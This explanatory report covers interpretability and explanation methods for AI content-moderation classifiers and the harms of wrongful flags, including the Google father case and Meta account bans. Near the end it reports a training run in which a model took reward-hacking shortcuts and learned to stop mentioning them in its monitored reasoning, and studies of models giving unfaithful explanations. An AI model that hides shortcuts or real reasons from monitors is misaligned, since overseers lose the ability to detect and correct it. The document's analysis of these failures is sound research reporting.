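On the merged collection of 48,049 posts, Abusaqer and colleagues found that logistic regression on word weights was right 87.8 percent of the time and RoBERTa about 91.5 percent, so RoBERTa made roughly 30 percent fewer errors. The gap might have been wider if the labels had separated hate from swearing, since a model based on word weights can easily detect swearwords.

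The gap is much larger on tasks that depend on intention. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) tested models on five collections of posts, with tasks that included telling hate speech from replies that oppose it. They scored the models by macro-F1, which averages F1 over the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The best model using conventional word-based features averaged about 0.54, while the best fine-tuned transformer, with about 560 million parameters, averaged 0.713.

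Their own method, a "concept bottleneck", reached 0.685, and on two of the five collections it beat every other model they tested. It asks a large language model whether each adjective in a list, such as "derogatory" or "degrading", describes the post, and records the probability that the answer starts with "yes". A small network with about 76,000 parameters then classifies the post from these probabilities alone. A reviewer can see which adjectives affected the classification and disagree with them.

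The method recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it moves part of the opacity to the earlier step in which a language model scores posts on adjectives. Nobody can see why the model gave a post its score for "derogatory", and Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not made language models transparent. Their classifier is interpretable in Rudin's sense only if one accepts the adjective scores as given, and most of the difficult judgement about irony or quotation is made in producing those scores.

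Rudin discusses two possible laws. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. On this evidence, it would rarely affect text moderation, because fully readable models do worse. It could matter more for detecting fraudulent accounts, where platforms have structured data such as account age and payment history. The weaker law would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are. That would suit moderation better, since users and regulators could see how much accuracy the platform gains from a black box for each category of harm.

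### Looking inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network computes by examining its internal numbers. Attention, the set of weights that determine how much a transformer draws on each word, is an obvious place to look. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) gives an example in which a standard model gave the most weight to "you", "go" and "back". After the model was trained on words that people had marked as decisive, the weight shifted to "hate" and "all". The new pattern looks more plausible, although "go back" can itself be the hostile part of a message to an immigrant. Critics also doubt that attention shows what drives the output.

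Individual neurons are also hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this happens because a network probably stores a feature, such as the idea of an insult, as a pattern across many neurons, and these patterns overlap.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these patterns. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the standard method. The autoencoder converts the network's internal numbers *x* into a much longer list of features *h*, then tries to rebuild *x* from *h*. Training minimises

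(error in rebuilding *x*)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the features in *h*)

The second term keeps most features at zero for any given text. When only a few features are active at a time, each one is more likely to stand for something a person can name.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) applied this to toxicity in two of Alibaba's language models. The researchers calculated how much more often each feature was active in toxic texts than in clean ones, and picked the few with the largest differences. They flagged any new text that activated at least one of these features. This rule reached an F1 above 0.90 in English, and a reviewer could trace every flag to a feature, a layer of the network and a word or part of a word.

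This improves on a single unexplained score. But the method doesn't require anyone to know what a feature means before using it, so a reviewer may learn which word activated "feature 4,017" without learning why. Half of the test texts were toxic. On such a set, a rule with 90 percent precision and 90 percent recall (the share of toxic texts caught) would flag one in ten clean texts, which is far too many for a platform where harm is rare. The features worked in many other languages, but they overlapped most between related languages, especially European ones.

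Looking inside a model can also reveal faults that accuracy figures don't show. *AudioSAE* (2026) describes a classifier for prompts about biological weapons that researchers built from such features. They found that it treated academic formatting as a sign of harmlessness, which people could exploit to get harmful prompts past it. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present a tool for finding such faults. It shows example texts that activate a feature and how often the classifier is right about them.

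Showing that a feature causes a decision is harder. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, found features for bias, deception and dangerous information that influenced the model's output in the expected ways, but the researchers say they have not shown that any of these features is useful for safety. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), a feature that responded to nearly every category of harm had a reversal rate, a measure of its causal effect, of only 5.6 percent. Either it had little effect by itself or neighbouring features did the same job. A reviewer who saw only that this feature was active could easily overestimate its importance.

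Probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal numbers, can mislead in a similar way. If a probe can predict hatefulness from those numbers, the information is present, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have picked up on something else. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) criticises earlier work on images for reporting a probe's accuracy without showing that it responds to context rather than simple properties of the picture. In a text example from *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), a probe for indirect signs that a patient was White pointed strongly to Russia and Eastern Europe, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the data.

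There is no agreed standard for judging this research yet. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in design and evaluation make it hard to say how well sparse autoencoders work. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) proposes asking whether researchers can read a safety signal inside a model, whether changing the signal changes the output, and whether they can change it without disturbing anything else. Outsiders can't answer these questions about a platform's classifier unless the company gives them access to the classifier's internal numbers.

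## Methods for explaining a flag and how far they can be trusted

Some methods for explaining a flag measure how the score responds to the words in a post, and others have a language model write out reasons. Like most methods, these don't require anyone to decode a network's internal features. Researchers judge explanations by how faithful they are to what the classifier responded to, and by how plausible they look to a human reader. "The post contains an insult" is a plausible reason for a hate speech flag, but it is unfaithful if the classifier was reacting to the author's dialect.

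### Changing the post and scoring it again

The simplest method, occlusion, deletes a word and scores the post again. In the word-list example, deleting "hang" from "Hang the traitors in parliament" lowered the score by 0.50, from 0.62 to 0.12. The reviewer sees either that difference next to the word or a highlight that is darker for larger differences.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software tries deletions and substitutions in the flagged post, looking for the smallest edit that brings its score below the threshold. The reviewer then reads something like "without this phrase, the system would not have flagged the post". Anyone with access to the classifier can check this by making the edit.

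Often, however, more than one such edit would work. If a post scores high only because it contains both "hang" and "traitors", deleting either word is enough to lower the score, and an author who hears about only one of them may think the other had no effect. An edit can also leave a broken sentence unlike anything in the training data, and the score for that sentence may be a poor guide to how the classifier treats normal ones.

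LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many copies of a post with random words missing and has the classifier score each copy. It then uses the scores to fit a weight for each word, counting copies that resemble the original more heavily. These word weights are the explanation, and they apply only to posts close to the original. LIME needs access to the classifier's scores but not its internal weights.

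*An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) gives examples of what a reviewer would see. For one tweet, the display shows 64 percent hate and 36 percent not hate, and highlights a sexist insult as the most influential word. For another, it shows 63 percent hate and highlights "yall" and "hoes", both of which the paper describes as strongly offensive or derogatory. But "yall" is an informal plural of "you", common in the American South and among Black Americans. To an engineer, that highlight is a warning that the classifier may penalise a dialect. People can easily read a highlighted word as offensive simply because the post was flagged.

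LIME's word list is an approximation. A post of 20 words has just over a million possible combinations of kept and deleted words, and LIME tests only a small sample of them, so a second run can produce different weights. A weighted list also cannot show when one word's effect depends on another word.

### Shapley values

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a rule from game theory to handle words whose effects on the score depend on each other. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how cooperating players could divide their winnings when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied the rule to machine learning in 2017. SHAP treats the words in the post as players and divides the score among them.

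The Shapley value of word *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of words in the post, *S* is a group of words that doesn't include *i*, |*S*| is the number of words in it, and *f*(*S*) is the score when only those words are present. The sum runs over every possible group *S*. The first bracket is the share of all possible word orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*. The second is what word *i* adds to the score when it joins *S*. The result is the average contribution of word *i* when the words are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

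Suppose someone uses a slur for their own group in a friendly way, and another phrase in the post makes this clear. Treat the slur and the context as two features, with these scores:

| Features present | Harm score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Slur only | 0.85 |
| Context only | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.25 |

There are two possible orders. If the slur comes first, it adds 0.80 and the context then takes away 0.60. If the context comes first, it adds nothing and the slur then adds 0.20. Each order counts for half:

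slur: ½ × 0.80 + ½ × 0.20 = +0.50

context: ½ × (−0.60) + ½ × 0 = −0.30

A reviewer would typically see the slur in red with +0.50 and the context in blue with −0.30. The two values add up to 0.20, which is the rise from 0.05 to 0.25.

Deleting the slur lowers the score by 0.20, and deleting the context raises it by 0.60, so neither Shapley value matches the effect of editing the post. The context affects the score only by cancelling most of the slur's effect, and the Shapley rule assigns half of that cancellation to each feature. A reviewer who sees −0.30 could easily conclude that the context phrase makes any post look less harmful.

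A different classifier could produce the same two Shapley values. Suppose its score is 0.05 with neither feature, 0.95 with the slur alone, 0.15 with the context alone and 0.25 with both. Depending on which feature is added first, the slur changes the score by +0.90 or +0.10 and the context changes it by −0.70 or +0.10, so the averages are again +0.50 and −0.30. But in this classifier the friendly phrase slightly raises the score when it appears alone, perhaps because it names the group. The Shapley values don't reveal this fault, which the platform would want to know about.

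Whoever sets up SHAP also has to choose how to represent a missing word. The software can delete the word, replace it with a neutral marker, or substitute words from other posts, and the choice can change the values. An exact calculation for a 20-word post would need over a million scores, so SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, another method from 2017, needs access to the network's weights. It starts from a neutral baseline, often an input made up entirely of zeros, and turns it gradually into the numbers that represent the post. At each step, software calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if one input number rose slightly. The value for input number *i* is

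IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* ] dα

where *x* stands for the post's numbers, *x′* for the baseline's, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the post. The integral is the average gradient along the way, and the method multiplies it by the total change in that number. In practice, software takes a limited number of steps and adds up the values for all the numbers that belong to a word. The reviewer sees highlighted words, as with SHAP, and the values again add up to the difference between the post's score and the baseline's.

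Dhara and Sheth applied both methods to their RoBERTa model, which they had trained on 20,000 news-site comments from the Civil Comments collection. They counted a comment as toxic if its toxicity rating was at least 0.5.

Dhara and Sheth found that SHAP put most of the weight on a few explicit words, such as insults, while integrated gradients spread it more widely. For one harmless comment, which the model rated non-toxic with 99.7 percent confidence, integrated gradients gave the highest values to "away" (0.221), "war" (0.195) and "to" (0.165). Knowing that "to" mattered is of little use to a reviewer. However, Dhara and Sheth think integrated gradients better capture the wider context of long comments.

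The explanations also differed by type of error. A single trigger word dominated in false alarms, while the weight in missed comments was weak and scattered because the toxicity was indirect or rhetorical.

Dhara and Sheth based this comparison on selected cases. They didn't count how often each pattern occurred or measure which method was more faithful, so SHAP's neater highlights may be easier to read without being more accurate. The worked examples apply SHAP to two comments and integrated gradients to a third. The researchers also chose comments the model was confident about, while platforms tend to send reviewers the ones it is unsure about.

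### Comparing highlights with people's marks

To measure plausibility, researchers need to know which words people would highlight. HateXplain, a collection from 2021, contains about 20,000 English posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that justified their label. Researchers use these marked words, called rationales, to grade an explanation method's highlights and sometimes to train the classifier.

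Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, did both. Whenever the model processed a harmful post during training, software produced an explanation of the score and penalised any difference from the human rationale. Training minimised

classification error + λ × Σ *rᵢ* log(*rᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

where *rᵢ* is word *i*'s share of the human marks, *eᵢ* is its share of the explanation's weight, and λ sets how much the match counts. The second term is zero if the two agree completely. The researchers trained a separate model with each of four explanation methods. Two were LIME and integrated gradients. The third was attention, and the fourth, gradient × input, multiplies each input number by the gradient at the post itself. Besides HateXplain, they used BullySent, a collection of about 6,400 posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

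They measured plausibility by how well the highlighted words matched the human marks, using F1. For faithfulness, they deleted the highlighted words and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. These are the results when software highlights every word above a set value:

| Method | HateXplain: match with human marks | HateXplain: fall in confidence | BullySent: match with human marks | BullySent: fall in confidence |
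|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

On HateXplain, attention was the most plausible method and integrated gradients was the most faithful. On BullySent, LIME matched people's marks best, but deleting the words it highlighted reduced the model's confidence only about half as much as deleting those highlighted by integrated gradients. A platform that chose its method by asking reviewers which highlights looked right would therefore pick a less faithful one in both languages.

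However, the faithfulness measure usually favours methods that highlight more words, since deleting a whole post removes all the evidence. This may account for part of integrated gradients' lead. On BullySent, deleting the words it highlighted lowered the model's confidence by 0.82 with a set cut-off, but by only 0.41 when the number of highlighted words was fixed.

The benefits of the extra training are less clear than Qureshi and colleagues suggest. Classification improved slightly, with F1 rising from 0.82 to at most 0.84 on HateXplain and from 0.83 to at most 0.85 on BullySent. They also conclude that the training made explanations more plausible and faithful, but they give no plausibility or faithfulness figures for the ordinary model, so readers can't check this. In the appendix, they describe attention as the most plausible method on both collections, but the main results contradict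 this for BullySent.

Plausibility depends on the model as well as the method. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) compared ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models with a version of RoBERTa trained to treat demographic groups more equally. That version was the most accurate of the three, and its explanations matched human marks best with both integrated gradients and SHAP. However, the study's measure for integrated gradients highlights roughly half the words in every post, far more than a reviewer would find useful.

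Training a model to produce better-looking explanations can make them less informative. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) trained hate speech models to rely less on words that name a race, gender or religion. Attention then became much worse at showing which predictions were still biased, especially in models whose training had used attention. Occlusion remained useful, probably because it measures how the score responds to a change in the post.

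Even a faithful highlight leaves out part of what a reviewer needs. *xList-Hate* (2026) points out that SHAP and LIME show which words are associated with a hateful label, but not whether the post meets a definition of hate speech.

### Why methods disagree about the same post

Qureshi and colleagues also checked whether the four methods ranked the words of a post in the same order. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance, and −1 if one reverses the other. The two methods that agreed most, attention and gradient × input, had a tau of about 0.45, so they put roughly 72 of every 100 pairs of words in the same order. LIME's tau with the other methods was close to zero or negative. Qureshi and colleagues attribute this to LIME scoring whole words while the others start from word fragments.

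Methods can disagree even if all of them work perfectly. Suppose a classifier's output is *x* × *y*², where *x* is the strength of "hang" and *y* the strength of "traitors". Each is 1 if the word is in the post and 0 if it isn't. The output is 1 if both words are present and 0 if either is missing. For a post that contains both, the methods give these values:

| Method | "Hang" | "Traitors" |
|---|---|---|
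| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 2 |

Deleting either word takes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each word full credit. The Shapley rule divides the credit equally, because whichever word is added second raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients average the gradient as both strengths rise together from 0 to 1. The average is ⅓ for "hang" and ⅔ for "traitors", because squaring *y* makes the output more sensitive to it. Gradient × input uses only the gradient at the end of that path, where a tiny change in *y* has twice the effect of the same change in *x*.

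All four calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so their average would have no clear meaning. A reviewer who wants to know whether the system would have flagged the post without "hang" needs the first row. When two methods highlight different words in a real post, an engineer can delete each word in turn and see how the score changes.

### What attributions can't establish

Researchers call the values that these methods assign to words attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what people can learn from attributions when the method is complete and linear. A method is complete if its values always add up to the difference between the post's score and the baseline's. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's value depends only on its own effect.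 SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the score rises or falls when a certain feature increases slightly, and can see only the attributions. The user adopts some rule, such as "a positive value means rising". Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest chance of being right for any rising model, and specificity its lowest chance of being right for any falling model. The theorem states that

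specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better combination of sensitivity and specificity than tossing a coin or always answering "rising". Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "rising" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

The proof works because completeness ties the attributions to the model's behaviour all the way from the baseline to the post, while the user's question concerns only small changes near the post. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can keep a model's behaviour near the post fixed and change it further away to give the feature any chosen attribution. A model whose output rises with the feature near the post and one whose output falls can therefore be given the same attribution, so the user can't use it to tell them apart.

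The theorem applies to flexible models, including neural networks of reasonable size, and to features that can take more than a few values. It doesn't strictly cover features that only record whether a word is present. But the same problem arises in the slur example, where two classifiers that respond differently to the friendly phrase produce identical Shapley values.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, because a worst-case proof doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. For a family of simple curves, the sign of the attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then tested neural networks on tabular data and images, where SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method beat guessing on images. They didn't test text, so the failure rate for moderation is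 unknown. Still, a reviewer shouldn't infer from a positive value alone that removing the word would lower the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then querying it many times. Tests on hate speech by Wang and colleagues support this advice. The researchers replaced words for one group with words for another, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and measured how much the model's confidence changed. This direct test was a reliable way to choose the fairest of several models, and none of the 16 explanation variants in the study consistently matched it.

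Explanations were better at identifying individual biased predictions. Wang and colleagues used gradient size to find which half of 4,000 predictions about race-related comments relied most on words naming a group. Changing the group named in the comment shifted the model's confidence by an average of 5.02 percentage points in that half and 0.09 in the other. A platform could use such a method to choose posts for closer checking, although the method can't prove that a particular flag was biased.

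After routine retraining, a user who appeals could also get a different main reason for the same flag, although the score has barely changed. Suppose "hang" and "traitors" nearly always occur together in the training posts. One classifier may then rely mainly on "hang" and another mainly on "traitors", with equal accuracy. A ranking that faithfully reflects each word's influence has to put "hang" first for one classifier and "traitors" first for the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated in this way, no method can rank every pair of them, do so faithfully, and give the same ranking for equally good models. A platform can avoid giving users conflicting reasons by reporting the two words as tied.

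### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can give a reviewer whole sentences that refer to the platform's rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) prompted a model, after it had made its decision, for a justification of two or three sentences with exact quotations from the policy. The prompt included the instruction "Do not describe your reasoning process or alternatives you considered". The result is an argument for the decision. A reviewer can check whether the quoted rule exists and whether the post breaks it, but not whether the rule influenced the decision.

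An explanation may be enough for some purposes even if it doesn't reflect what caused the flag. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models that point reviewers to the relevant clauses of a long rulebook. A reviewer can use the right clause whatever caused the flag, though that doesn't show that such help improves decisions. Faithfulness matters more to an engineer looking for bias, or to a user who is legally entitled to the actual reasons.

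A well-written explanation can also make a decision seem more reliable than it is. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) tested models on detecting undisclosed advertising by influencers. Adding the full text of the regulations to the prompt made the explanations seem more helpful but didn't consistently improve the classifications.

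*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses the terms "incomplete" and "unsound" for two ways a written explanation can be unfaithful. An incomplete explanation omits something that influenced the answer, such as the author's dialect. An unsound one cites something that had no influence, such as an insult the model would not have flagged in another post.

Early research found many incomplete explanations. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the main results. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often gave stereotyped answers and then justified them step by step without mentioning the feature behind the stereotype. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues tested how much a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes first. The dependence varied by task and was often weaker in larger models.

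These figures say little about newer models. Many of the early tests planted a misleading cue in the question and checked whether the model admitted using it, and newer models seldom fall for such cues. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore tested whether a model's explanation helps others predict what it will do next. They had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question with one or two details changed. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues calculated

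gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent of the possible improvement. The models' gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so their explanations contained useful information. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictions were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, at 5.8 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 6.4 percent, had among the lowest rates of highly misleading explanations.

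Most of the gain came from information that any sensible explanation would provide. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This drop suggests that a model's own explanation also contains some information about how that model decides.

The explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6 percent, compared with 43 percent for predicting diabetes. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the principle, though plausible, couldn't explain both choices.

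Mayne and colleagues didn't test content moderation. Deciding whether a joke is hateful is probably more like a moral dilemma than a diagnosis, so the lower figure may be the better guide. A platform can run a similar test itself. If the stated reason for removing a post is a threat, staff can swap the ethnic group the post mentions and see whether the model's decision stays the same.

Asking a language model whether a decision was biased is a poor substitute for this test. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, check 4,000 of its own hate speech predictions for bias. It labeled only 86 as biased, and swapping the group changed its confidence less in those 86 than in the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI, labeled 399 as biased. These were more sensitive to the swap than the rest, but the gradient method still separated biased from unbiased predictions far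 better.

A company can also make written reasons less faithful by training directly on them. During training, a model sometimes takes shortcuts that earn a high grade without doing the task properly. If the training also rewards or penalizes what the model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning the shortcuts while still taking them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which this happened (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The model failed to mention 11.2 percent of the shortcuts it took at the start of the run and 36.4 percent by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable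 run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline. Google did not use the run for any production model.

The same thing could happen in moderation. Suppose a platform penalises its model for mentioning an author's ethnicity in its reasons, to try to make its decisions fairer. The model may stop mentioning ethnicity while its decisions still depend on it. The platform would do better to penalise decisions that change when staff swap the author's ethnicity for another, and to leave the written reasons out of the grading.

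## What wrong flags do to people

A person who is wrongly flagged can lose some of their audience, a post or their account or, in the worst cases, face a police investigation. The classifier's mistake may be no bigger in the worst cases than in the mildest. The damage depends on what action the platform ties to the score, and on whether it treats the score as a judgement about one post or about the person who posted it.

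### From lost readers to a police file

Demotion is the mildest consequence of a wrong flag and the hardest to notice. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that influencers used to tens of thousands of likes saw their reach collapse when they posted about Palestinians during the May 2021 fighting between Israel and Hamas. An author in this position can't easily tell whether the platform has demoted the post or readers have lost interest.

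Removing a post affects the public as well as its author. A former reporter in Aleppo told the AP that Facebook had erased most of his records of Syrian government attacks on neighbourhoods and hospitals, citing graphic content. EFF quotes a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes disappears this way.

Losing an account can mean losing contacts, photos and a business. Instagram shut down The Vulva Gallery, an account its creator had worked on for nine years and that was their main source of income, according to The Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom.

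US law requires companies that find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which alerts the police. Even if the police drop the case, they may keep copies of the person's data, and NCMEC adds new abuse images to the hash database that companies use for matching. People rarely learn what a police or security file contains about them, so few mistakes at this stage become public.

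### How a judgement about a post becomes one about a person

On many platforms, a removal adds a strike to the account, and enough strikes lead to restrictions or a ban. Meta commissioned a report on the May 2021 conflict from the consultancy BSR. According to The Intercept (2022), the report found that Meta had given users "false" strikes for posts it removed by mistake, and that these strikes reduced the users' visibility.

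Strike systems magnify differences in error rates. Suppose a platform bans anyone with three strikes, and its classifier wrongly removes 0.1 percent of harmless posts in standard English and 1 percent in a dialect. If two people each post 200 harmless items, the standard English writer has roughly a 1 in 900 chance of a ban and the dialect writer about 1 in 3. A tenfold difference in errors per post becomes a nearly 300-fold difference in the chance of a ban. This calculation treats each error as independent. In practice, someone who often uses a word that triggers wrong removals will collect strikes faster.

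A platform can also judge people by content they didn't post. Schneider (2025) reports in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* that Meta changed its guidelines in July 2025 so that it could disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content. The previous version mentioned only restricting some features.

Even when a file is correctly flagged, the person who uploaded it can be wrongly penalised. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google suspended the accounts of Mark Russo, an app developer who had uploaded a widely used AI training dataset without knowing that it contained abuse images. Russo reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, but he couldn't get into his accounts for months.

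EFF cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported to the authorities for CSAM. In 75 percent of them, the users had no malicious intent, and some had sent the images out of outrage or as a bad joke. Sharing such images still harms the children in them, but an image's score doesn't show why someone sent it. Hash matching can also flag files that aren't abuse material. LinkedIn manually reviewed 75 accounts reported to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 because of hash matches, and it confirmed abuse material in only 31 cases.

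### The father whom Google reported

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* made the best-documented case public in August 2022. On a Friday night in February 2021, Mark, a father in San Francisco who asked the paper to use only his first name, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen and painful, and took photos to track the problem. A nurse told the family by phone to send pictures before a video consultation the next morning. The photos helped the doctor diagnose the problem and prescribe antibiotics, which quickly cleared it up.

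Mark's phone automatically backed up the photos to Google, whose classifier flagged them as child abuse. The photos were new, so no hash could have matched them. Google had introduced this classifier in 2018 to find images of victims whom nobody had yet identified.

Under Google's procedure, a human moderator then checks whether a flagged image meets the federal definition of CSAM. The company had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would recognise medical conditions. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said the reviewers had not detected a rash or redness in Mark's photos. The reviewers could not tell from the images that a nurse had asked for photos.

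Two days after Mark took the photos, Google disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal. Google employees also looked through all his family photos, according to EFF. Lilley said they found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son waking up one morning.

Google reported Mark to the authorities. Within a week of the photos, the San Francisco police had obtained a warrant for everything in his account, including his messages, internet searches and location history.

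Mark had worked as an engineer on a tool for taking down videos that users had flagged. He knew that such systems often include human review, and assumed that the reviewer would clear him. He appealed and explained the infection, but a few days later Google refused to restore the account and gave no further explanation. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. He also lost his phone number, because his plan was with Google, so he couldn't receive the security codes for his accounts elsewhere.

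The police investigator, Nicholas Hillard, concluded that "no crime occurred". He couldn't reach Mark, whose phone number and email address no longer worked, so Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that December. Mark asked him to tell Google that he was innocent, but Hillard said there was nothing he could do. Mark appealed to Google again with the police report, without success. In 2022 Google notified him that it was deleting the account permanently. He considered suing but decided it wasn't worth the cost of about $7,000. The police still had a copy of his data on a thumb drive, and he hoped to recover his photos from it.

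The day after Mark's troubles started, the same thing happened to a father in Houston named Cassio, who had photographed his son at a paediatrician's request. The police cleared Cassio after he showed them his messages with the doctor, but he didn't get his account back either. Google stood by both decisions. NCMEC's count of more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021 included both men's sons.

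When Mark's wife learned that NCMEC shares hashes of new abuse images with technology companies, she deleted the photos from her iPhone, afraid that Apple might flag her too. If NCMEC added an innocent photo by mistake, other companies' systems would treat it as a known abuse image.

Google's process included a human check, which failed to correct the classifier. The reporter, who saw Mark's photos, understood why they were flagged, since they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. But the police could consider information outside the images, such as Cassio's messages with the doctor. EFF suspects there are hundreds or thousands of similar cases. Nobody knows the number, but Google filed over 600,000 reports of abuse material in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts as a result.

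### The account bans of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, tens of thousands of Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, often for child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes the case of Ryan, a former teacher from London whom Instagram banned in May. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed his case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and apologised. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, the company banned him again, this time from Facebook too. He got his Facebook account back two days later, but not his Instagram account, and he worried that the police would come to his door.

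The complaints continued in 2026. WRTV's *Indy restaurant owner says Meta wrongfully accused her of child exploitation* describes Christina Hodgeson, who owns three restaurants in Indianapolis and lost her account on 30 March. Someone then took over a restaurant's page and posted drama videos on it, and she could not tell her customers what had happened. In Massachusetts, Boston 25 News heard from dozens of users with the same problem, and the state attorney general's office confirmed that complaints about lock-outs had risen.

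*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises two cases from the New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers until Meta flagged her accounts for fraud and deception. A week after she appealed, Meta told her it had rejected the appeal and she could not ask for another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. In her case, the system may have been right about the material and wrong only about who was responsible.

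Wrong bans can also interrupt political campaigns. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action to encourage early voting. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that the account's administrators could not access it for several more hours.

These cases don't show how common wrongful bans are. A petition against such bans had over 36,000 signatures in mid-2025 and more than 64,000 in 2026, but a signature doesn't prove that Meta made a mistake. Meta admitted an error affecting Facebook Groups in June 2025 but denied a wider problem. In 2026 a spokesman said that Meta's older tools had made all five bans the Times had asked about, and that its new tools make fewer mistakes than people.

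The number of decisions has grown, however. Meta acted on 4.6 million pieces of content for child sexual exploitation in the first quarter of 2025 and 9.9 million in the fourth. At a constant error rate, the number of mistakes would have more than doubled.

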